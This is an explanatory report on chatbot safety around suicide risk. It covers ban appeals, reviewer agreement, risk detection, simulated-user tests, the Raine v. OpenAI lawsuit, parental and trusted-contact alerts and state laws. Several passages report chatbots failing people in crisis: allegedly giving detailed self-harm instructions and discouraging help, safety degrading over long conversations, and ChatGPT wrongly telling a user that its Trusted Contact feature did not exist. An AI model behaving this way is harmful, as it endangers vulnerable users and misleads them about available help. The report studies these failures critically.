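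A scientist who is banned might be innocent. Anthropic and OpenAI both let people appeal a ban through an online form, where the scientist can supply evidence that wasn't in the conversation, such as an employer's confirmation or a biosafety committee's approval. Knowing what the company objected to would help the scientist appeal, but a detailed explanation would also help an attacker avoid the next flag, so companies have a reason to keep their explanations vague.

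If a company deletes a flagged conversation before the user appeals, the reviewer has only the classifier's score and the user's account of it. Keeping flagged conversations for longer than 30 days reduces users' privacy but can make appeals fairer.

In the European Union, social media users have clearer rights than chatbot users. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must accept complaints about a suspension for at least six months and can't rely on automated systems alone to decide them. The rule applies to services that spread users' content to the public, which a chatbot doesn't do in a private conversation. A banned chatbot user may have to rely instead on data protection law, which gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions.

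The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how often bans are wrong, because many wrongly banned users never appeal and some users who broke the rules do. A company could get a better estimate by having a second team review a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody contested.

### How far reviewers agree

The whole loop treats reviewers' decisions as correct, but reviewers often disagree. Simple percentages can hide this, because most flagged cases are harmless and two people who nearly always answer "harmless" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

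κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call 5% of cases harmful, they will agree on 90.5% of cases by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.015/0.095, or about 0.16. When one reviewer calls a case harmful, the other agrees one time in five.

A clear policy may not be enough to make reviewers agree. In 2016, Björn Ross and colleagues asked people to judge tweets about refugees and showed some of them Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Those who read the definition moved somewhat towards it, but they didn't agree with one another any more reliably. Trained professionals with detailed guidelines should do better, but it is hard to say how much better because AI companies rarely publish how well their reviewers agree.

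Even a small rate of reviewer error can greatly inflate an estimate of missed harm. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, a sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges will produce about ten false misses. If the sample also contains two real misses, the company would count about twelve, six times the true number. A second reviewer should check every apparent miss without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

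### The reviewers' work

Reviewing conversations can also be unpleasant and monotonous. At the medium threshold in the earlier example, where 95 of 5,095 flags were correct, a reviewer would read about 53 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flags would take one person more than ten working weeks. Using a language model to clear the obvious false positives saves time, but a larger share of what people then review is disturbing.

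Most evidence about how reviewing harmful content affects reviewers comes from social media moderators. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In 2024, more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder as part of another lawsuit. People who sue aren't a representative sample, so these cases can't show how common the damage is.

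A 2024 survey of content moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often tended to be worse off, while supportive colleagues seemed to help. The survey measured everyone at a single point in time, so it can't prove what caused their symptoms.

Chatbot reviewers mostly read text, which may be easier to bear than videos of killings, but a long conversation with someone in despair may affect them in ways that a short post doesn't. Employers can limit the hours spent on the worst material, rotate reviewers between subjects and pay for counselling. They can also let reviewers read a summary before deciding whether to open the full conversation, which would also protect the user's privacy.

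## Recognising a user at risk and changing the reply

A user who tells a chatbot that they want to die reads its reply within seconds, but human reviewers usually read the conversation hours or days later, so the automated system has to get the reply right. Blocking, the usual response to a question about nerve agents, is a bad default here. A notice that the message broke the rules offers no help, and the user may learn from it that admitting suicidal thoughts ends the conversation.

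A user at risk may have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, and the log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist didn't know how serious her situation was. If ChatGPT had ended the conversations, she would have lost the one place where she was talking about it. But her mother believes that the chatbot also kept her from opening up to other people, so a chatbot that is always available to listen carries risks too.

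### Withholding information and answering the person

A good reply to a user at risk withholds dangerous information and supports the user. A chatbot might do only one of these, by refusing coldly or by responding warmly but still giving out the information.

Withholding self-harm methods is easier to automate than responding well to a person at risk, because the same rule can apply to everyone. A classifier can check a reply for methods whether the user is in danger, curious or writing a thesis. A good response depends on what the user has said about themselves, perhaps days earlier, so checking only the latest reply can't ensure one.

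OpenAI's approach, which it calls "safe completion", is for the model to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and answer the rest cautiously. If someone asks how to tell their sister about their suicidal thoughts and also asks about suicide methods, the reply can help them talk to their sister and decline to discuss methods.

In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues tested whether chatbots withhold answers to risky questions about suicide. They had clinicians rank 30 questions by risk, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of them directly answered the highest-risk questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones, such as requests for statistics, but Gemini often declined even these. All three were less consistent on the questions in between. In a test of this kind, a chatbot can score well for declining even if it does so unkindly.

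### Detecting the risk

Explicit statements are the simplest case, but a classifier still has to identify who they are about and whether they refer to the past or the present. "I want to die", "my brother says he wants to die" and "I wanted to die when I was fifteen" use similar words. The first user needs immediate support, the second needs advice on helping their brother, and the third may need only a kind word and a question about how things are now.

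Recognising risk from indirect cues takes more inference. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) summarises a 2025 test by Jared Moore and colleagues in which a user mentioned losing their job and then asked a factual question. Each message was harmless on its own, but a counsellor would have found the question alarming in that context. GPT-4o simply answered it.

#### Signals spread over time

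Several weak signals together can be much better evidence of risk than any one alone. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and three remarks (about not sleeping, being a burden and giving away a treasured possession) are each five times as common among them as among everyone else. One remark raises the probability of risk to about 0.75%. If the remarks are independent within each group, all three together multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which raises the probability to about 16%.

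A classifier that scored each message alone would never get above 0.75%, below the 2% that justified a helpline notice in the earlier example. One that read the whole conversation would easily exceed 2%. The true figure would be lower than 16%, because sleeplessness and feeling like a burden often occur together in people who aren't suicidal, but reading the whole conversation would still help.

Signs of risk may also be spread across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't specify how long.

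In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases, the May 2026 updates improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% in long single conversations. Across several conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate for either figure, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%.

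Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more because a mistake can affect later conversations. If a summary wrongly attributes a fictional character's thoughts to the user, ChatGPT may treat that person's harmless questions as risky for some time. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in the quality of everyday chats, but few everyday users would have had such a summary.

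#### Fiction and research

A novelist, a nursing student or a bereaved father may write about suicide at length, whether or not they are in danger. A person can give their own suicidal thoughts to a character because that feels easier than writing "I", and a classifier can't reliably distinguish this from ordinary fiction using the text alone.

A chatbot doesn't always need to know whether a story about self-harm is about the writer. Either way, the reply can help with the character's grief and the family's reaction while leaving out the method of self-harm. It can also gently ask how the writer is doing, which has little downside. But answering every request for a sad poem with a helpline number will annoy people and may train them to ignore the number.

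Transluce, an independent research lab, reported in an August 2026 evaluation that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

### Changing the reply

#### Supportive wording

A supportive reply acknowledges what the person said, asks about their safety and encourages them to contact someone they trust. Asking directly about suicide does not appear to plant the idea. In 2014, Tommy Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and found that none reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. In those studies people asked the questions, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots, but it is a good reason not to train models to avoid the subject.

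Clinicians don't always agree on which replies are good. More than 170 of them contributed to the work described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and those who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If they had rated half the replies undesirable, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.42 to 0.54. They still judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. That difference is large enough to be believable despite the disagreement, at least for the 630 responses compared.

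#### Helpline notices

A helpline can appear in the model's reply or in a banner that the product adds. The model can fit the suggestion to the conversation, but it may also leave it out. A banner triggered by a classifier doesn't depend on the model, so it can appear even when the reply is poor.

The crisis line number has to be right for the user's country. ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). The article also reported plans for one-click access to emergency services.

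ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted the service. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die must be "connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment". One death can't show that notices are useless, since such stories leave out people who called and recovered. But displaying a number is a much weaker step than a conversation with a counsellor, and counting the notices shown doesn't measure how many people got help. ChatGPT can also alert a person the user has chosen in advance, but NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that new users were unlikely to discover this optional feature.

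#### Routing to another model

By October 2025, OpenAI was also sending sensitive conversations that began on other models to safer ones, so that users in crisis would get the model that responds best. The biology fallback on Claude Fable also switches models, but to a less knowledgeable one.

Switching to another model can upset a user who is attached to the first. The new model may use a different tone, and a person who has just disclosed something painful could take the change as a rejection. A company can reduce this risk by giving the new model the full conversation and having it continue in a similar style.

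### Three companies' approaches

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) describes a small classifier that scans active conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When the classifier detects either, the app shows a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries.

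In October 2024, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced a pop-up that directed users to the US suicide lifeline when triggered by certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. In November 2025, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

| Company | How it looks for risk | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model's own training, with summaries of earlier warning signs | A supportive reply, local helplines and sometimes another model |
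| Anthropic, as of December 2025 | The model's own training, with a separate classifier | A supportive reply and a banner with local helplines |
| Character.AI, as of October 2024 | Phrases in the user's message | A pop-up with the US lifeline |

A list of phrases is the weakest of these detectors, because it misses indirect language and can't easily tell a user's own words from a character's. Both problems are worse on a companion service, where almost everything is roleplay. But the table covers only what each company chose to describe, and Character.AI's system may have become more sophisticated since.

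Anthropic's own tests show that long conversations are harder for its models than single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of conversations with several turns. When it had to continue real conversations that older models had handled badly, it responded appropriately in 70%. The previous model, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2%, 56% and 36% on the same three tests, so the two models were nearly equal on single messages but far apart in conversations.

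### How many users show signs of risk

The 0.15% in the earlier example is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI defined the warning signs in detailed guides that outside mental health experts reviewed, then looked for those signs in real traffic. It called the analysis initial and said the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Because these conversations are so rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be false positives. Missed cases would lower the estimate, and OpenAI didn't publish a margin of error.

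NPR was still using this estimate in August 2026, when it applied the rate to 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published a month later, gives more than one billion weekly users, which at the same rate would mean more than 1.5 million people. The increase comes entirely from the larger user count, so it doesn't show whether the rate has changed since 2025.

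The estimate shows that there are far too many conversations involving suicidal thoughts for human reviewers to read each one as it happens. It doesn't show that ChatGPT causes those thoughts. In a US government survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide during 2023, so any popular chatbot will have some users who have done so.

### OpenAI's tests with simulated users

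OpenAI's standard safety test gives a chatbot a fixed conversation and evaluates its last reply. A second test uses another model to play a user in distress. The simulated user reacts to what the chatbot writes, so a bad early answer can make the rest of the conversation worse. OpenAI makes these users realistic but adversarial, and measures the share of all the chatbot's messages that comply with its policy.

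OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on that August's ChatGPT updates, gives both sets of scores for self-harm.

| Model | Last reply in a fixed conversation | All replies to a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.937 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.934 | 0.901 |
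| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.932 | 0.911 |

The June model and Sol, which replaced it for paying users, scored almost the same on the fixed test. With simulated users, the share of replies that broke the policy rose from 3.3% for the June model to 9.9% for Sol. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression.

The score counts individual messages, so it can make a conversation look safer than it is. If failures were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have an 88% chance of at least one violation at Sol's rate and a 49% chance at the June model's. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower both figures. The test cases are also deliberately difficult, so ordinary users should encounter far fewer violations.

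OpenAI released Sol anyway. A trial with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the online and offline results differed. OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.1 report that online measurements capture how common a problem is among real users, while its offline tests resemble a worst case. But the worst cases matter most for suicide, and an online trial can easily miss a change in something so rare, so the trial offers some reassurance about typical conversations and much less about the most dangerous ones.

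Routing people in crisis to a company's most capable model can send them to one that does worse on self-harm safety. On the simulated self-harm test, OpenAI gave the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, a score of 0.856, compared with 0.947 for the July version of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.977 for the older GPT-5.4.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated tests for self-harm, other mental health problems and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI found no significant difference between the smaller GPT-6 models and their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Since scores have both risen and fallen, a routing rule needs retesting whenever a model changes.

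### Independent tests

Moen collects several tests by outside researchers. The one covering the most products was published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues gave 29 chatbots a series of prompts based on a standard clinical scale for suicide risk, with the simulated user in greater danger at each prompt. None of the chatbots met the full standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and 14 were inadequate, often because they failed to give emergency contact details or to understand the context.

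The main result depends on how strict the standard is, since just over half of the products passed the looser one. Leaving out an emergency number is still a basic failure, and a simple banner would fix it. Most of the products were specialised mental health apps, and the study is a poor guide to the language models of late 2026.

Moen also reports that a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 short invented cases involving suicidal thoughts. The product appears to be ChatGPT Health, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested for a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They found that the banner appeared more often when patients mentioned no specific method than when they named one, the opposite of what a clinician would want.

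With only 14 vignettes, the true rate could be between about 8% and 58%, and a reply without a banner may still have recommended help in its text. But the pattern is more worrying than the rate, because lowering the threshold isn't enough to fix a system that shows the banner for less serious cases and not for more serious ones.

Transluce's evaluation is much larger. The lab tested 77 versions of chatbot models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The oldest version dates from May 2024 and the newest from July 2026. The researchers ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis, who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and looked at 14 kinds of behaviour.

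OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real users talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their apps differ from their APIs, the interfaces that developers use. Most outside testers use the API, which may lack the app's banners, routing and summaries of earlier conversations, so their tests can underestimate how well the app protects people.

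Transluce's main finding, that newer models handle obvious crises much better, agrees with the companies' own results. This makes the improvement more credible, although the simulations are partly based on data that the companies selected. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts to cover conversations that crisis tests leave out, such as those about everyday stress or supporting a friend.

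### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the parents allege that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed instructions, romanticised suicide and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm but did not intervene.

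According to the complaint, 181 of those messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, and the number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If this is right, the classifier detected the risk, and the failure lay in what the product did with the scores. More than half of the flags scored 50% or less, so many of them would have been weak grounds for drastic action on their own. The rise over four months is much stronger evidence than any single score, but a system can detect it only by tracking flags over time.

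In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules before Adam's death, replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about suicide with one to keep the user talking. This is a serious objection to the case against blocking. Continuing the conversation helps only if the model also withholds dangerous information and keeps directing the person towards other people, and a model that does neither would be worse than one that refuses.

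Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager to seek help. In its formal answer to the Raines in November 2025, the company said the chatbot had done so more than 100 times. It also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and had been at risk before he began using ChatGPT. Both sides' main claims could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give harmful help in another.

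In a statement published the same day as the lawsuit, OpenAI agreed with its critics that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

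The admission doesn't establish what caused Adam Raine's death or whether OpenAI is legally liable, and his parents' complaint and the company's answer each give only one side's account. NPR reported in August 2026 that many AI companies were facing lawsuits from the families of people who had died by suicide after prolonged conversations with chatbots.

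## Bringing in people: reviewers, parents, trusted contacts and emergency services

A helpline notice relies on the user to seek help, which they may be in no state to do. For some ChatGPT users, OpenAI also alerts someone who knows them. It began with the parents of teenagers in September 2025 and added a similar option for adults in May 2026. For both kinds of self-harm alert, an automated flag sends the case to a human reviewer, who decides whether to alert that person.

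### Alerts to parents

A parent can get an alert only after linking their ChatGPT account to the teenager's. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts are then on by default, though the system may not be able to send any for a few hours.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation if the automated system detects possible self-harm. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* added alerts about eating disorders, which reviewers also check before OpenAI sends them.

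The message gives the type of concern and some advice. It doesn't include any of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript if the parent asks for one. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts. OpenAI tells the parent when this happens.

OpenAI accepted from the start that some alerts would be false alarms, because it thought alerting a parent needlessly was better than staying silent. This is probably right for a teenager with a kind and sensible parent, since a false alarm leads to little more than an awkward conversation.

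### Tests of the parental alert

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, tested the alerts in August and September 2026 for its report *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and played teenagers in crisis. They talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

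The institute did get four alerts during its wider testing, which ran for weeks on accounts with hundreds of prompts. Two arrived before OpenAI launched its teen mode, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of the testing on those topics, but neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't have told whether it was still going on.

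The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious a disclosure is. OpenAI objected that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, quotes a spokesperson as saying that most of the tests might have finished before the three hours were up. The institute checked, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

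The accounts with the longest histories had also been linked the longest, so the tests can't fully separate the two explanations. But OpenAI's objection doesn't cover the accounts linked for more than three hours. Even if there were only six of those, zero alerts would be unlikely from a system that catches more than about 39% of such cases. OpenAI doesn't dispute that a parent who links the accounts because they are worried tonight may get no alerts for the first few hours.

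Teenagers needed the alerts partly because the chatbot's replies often didn't point them to other help. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports how often ChatGPT named a hotline in reply to prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. It did so in 33% of replies before the teen mode launched and 23% afterwards, though after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the teen mode may not have caused the drop.

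### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the version for adults. Combined with the current help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it gives this sequence:

1. The user chooses one adult in ChatGPT's settings and supplies an email address and, ideally, a phone number. The contact has a week to accept. The feature isn't available on business or school accounts.
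2. If automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or ChatGPT itself.

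The message says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to check in. It contains no quotations. OpenAI's sample doesn't indicate whether the user described a plan for that evening or expressed general despair, so the contact has to ask. The sample also warns that the message may not reflect how the person feels at that moment, and tells the contact to call emergency services if they fear for the person's immediate safety.

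The May announcement referred to self-harm, but the current help page refers only to suicide. An adult who injures themselves without wanting to die may therefore no longer qualify.

OpenAI promises that no conversation goes to reviewers for this feature unless ChatGPT has first warned the user. Warning users first respects their choice, but it also gives someone who has changed their mind time to remove the contact. OpenAI doesn't say whether removing the contact after the warning would stop the alert.

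#### How much an hour matters

In 2009, Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues published interviews with 82 people who had recently attempted suicide. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. An alert that takes an hour would come too late for many of them, but it could still help someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT for months.

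Roughly 1.5 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes reviewing each case would take more than 6,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes a small team, so most cases must never reach it, either because few people have set up a trusted contact or because the threshold for review is high.

### Who knows the feature exists

In September 2026, an NPR reporter found that she, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never been told about Trusted Contact. A colleague opened a new account and saw no mention of it during setup. When she asked about the feature directly, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations, though OpenAI said it was working on that.

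OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That person would then have to choose a contact, send an invitation and wait for an answer during a crisis. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

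An invented example shows why enrolment matters. Suppose 5% of users at risk have a trusted contact, the classifier detects 80% of those users, reviewers confirm 80% of the detected cases, and 70% of the contacts reach the person in time. The feature would reach 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 2.2%, of the people at risk. A perfect classifier would increase this to only 2.8%, while 50% enrolment with the original classifier would increase it to 22%.

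Some people will never enrol. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which makes them less likely to nominate a contact. But people in peer support groups run by Ursula Whiteside's non-profit said they would like to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The feature may work best for people who already know they are prone to crises and have talked about it with someone.

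Parental alerts have a similar problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute argues in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

### Other companies' paths

Anthropic and Character.AI have described shorter processes, which end when Anthropic's banner or Character.AI's pop-up gives the user a phone number or a link. The user then has to make contact, and the helpline's counsellor starts without knowing what the user told the chatbot.

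A fuller handover would resemble what helplines call a warm transfer, in which the first counsellor stays on the line until the next one answers. A chatbot could open a text conversation with a counsellor and, if the user agreed, pass on a short summary. This would spare someone in distress having to explain everything again. Such handovers would also send many more people to helplines, which would need enough staff to answer them.

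In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would notify parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms. It said it planned similar alerts for conversations with its AI.

Some specialised products act faster than ChatGPT. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and presumably collect a parent's number when the teenager signs up.

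### When the police or an ambulance get involved

In September 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). When it launched parental controls later that month, OpenAI said it was still working out when to contact the emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* went further than OpenAI's announcement, describing notifications to law enforcement as part of the launch.

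OpenAI's current instructions for both features leave the emergency call to the parent or the trusted contact. This has a practical advantage, because a relative is likely to know where the person is, while a chatbot company may have only an email address and a rough location.

OpenAI does contact the police in other cases, and it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the figure comes from a post about violence and has no breakdown. It therefore doesn't show how many referrals, if any, concerned suicide. Rijo adds in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison.

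In 2017, Facebook began using automated detection to find posts suggesting suicide risk. Staff reviewed the posts and contacted local emergency services in the most serious cases. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said this had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook didn't publish what happened to those people or how many of the visits were unnecessary.

### Contacting someone without consent

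The case for contacting someone is clearest when nobody else knows about the danger. In Rottenberg's case, a parent, friend or therapist might have acted on a short message. Most therapists can do something when a client's life is at risk. US rules vary by state and often permit disclosure without requiring it, although Axios wrote that a human therapist would have had to report the danger.

Trusted Contact avoids much of the ethical difficulty because the user agrees to it in advance. Parental alerts are harder to justify, since a teenager may accept the link under pressure. Calling the police to the home of an adult who hasn't consented is the hardest to justify.

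One objection is that people will stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to tell someone. In a 1997 trial, Carol Ford and colleagues played 562 high-school students a recording of a visit to a doctor. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 67% said they would be willing to return, compared with 53% of those who didn't. That difference is large enough to matter, and a teenager who doesn't trust ChatGPT can switch within a minute to a chatbot that sends no alerts.

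A parent may also be part of the danger. One of the institute's invented teenagers was a 14-year-old whose mother had died and whose father was abusive. She told ChatGPT that she would be in serious danger if it contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but a careful reviewer might well have decided not to send one. A child like this needs help from a different adult, such as a child protection worker. OpenAI's published steps for parental alerts don't provide for that, and a teenager can be linked to only one parent or guardian at a time.

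False alarms are more serious when the recipient can use force. About one in five people fatally shot by police in the United States since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to The Washington Post's records. This is a good reason to send a mental health team, where one exists, instead of armed officers, although the figure doesn't measure the risk of an individual welfare visit, which is surely small.

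US schools provide the closest comparison. Many use software that scans students' accounts for signs of self-harm and alerts school officials after staff check the flags. In 2025, the Associated Press reported that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, had judged almost two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts in ten months to be non-issues. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations or admissions. These figures don't show how many students the alerts saved or harmed. Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at RAND reviewed this kind of monitoring in 2023 and found very little evidence on its benefits or risks.

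### Evidence from suicide prevention

Researchers have studied human contact with people at risk for decades, though in hospitals and on helplines, not through chatbots.

In 2001, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published a trial of 843 patients who had refused or dropped out of care after a hospital stay for depression or suicide risk. For five years, about half received short, friendly letters that asked nothing of them. Fewer of these patients died by suicide than the others, and the difference was statistically significant for the first two years. Later results have been more modest. In 2015, Allison Milner and colleagues pooled trials of letters, cards and phone calls and found no significant reduction in the share of people who harmed themselves again, although the number of repeat episodes fell.

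More active support looks promising. In a 2018 study of 1,640 patients in US veterans' emergency departments, Barbara Stanley and colleagues compared patients who received a written safety plan and follow-up calls with patients who received usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of the patients with plans showed suicidal behaviour, against 5.3% of the others. The study compared different hospitals instead of assigning patients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The calls also came from trained staff who had the patient's plan, whereas a trusted contact gets a short message and a link to advice.

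The evidence on helplines is encouraging but limited. Madelyn Gould and colleagues found in 2007 that suicidal callers to US crisis lines were less suicidal by the end of the call. The study had no comparison group, because it would have been unethical to deny callers help, so some might have calmed down anyway.

Helplines also show that consent is often possible even in an emergency. In a 2016 study of 491 calls from people at imminent risk, Gould and colleagues found that counsellors got the caller to cooperate in keeping safe in about three-quarters of cases and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. A chatbot company that contacts the police as soon as it flags a user skips the attempt to get the user's cooperation, which succeeded in most of these calls.

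Involuntary hospitalisation can do harm, at least in borderline cases. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues (2025) studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom some doctors would have hospitalised against their will and others would have released. Which doctor a person saw was largely a matter of chance. Hospitalising these people against their will nearly doubled their probability of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The result doesn't apply to people whom almost any doctor would hospitalise. But a company working only from text will probably have many borderline cases, so a forced hospital visit may not be the safe default.

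### What the law requires

California's SB 243 and New York's companion-chatbot law both require a crisis protocol. They cover chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with a user but exclude tools such as customer-service bots. ChatGPT may well fall under them, because many people use it for companionship.

| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
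| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Publication | Details of the protocol on the company's website | None required |
| Reporting | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 1, 2027 | None required |
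| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

A referral notice satisfies the central duty in both states. Neither law requires a company to have a person review the case, notify a relative or call an ambulance. A company that does no more than give users a phone number can therefore comply if its detection works reasonably well.

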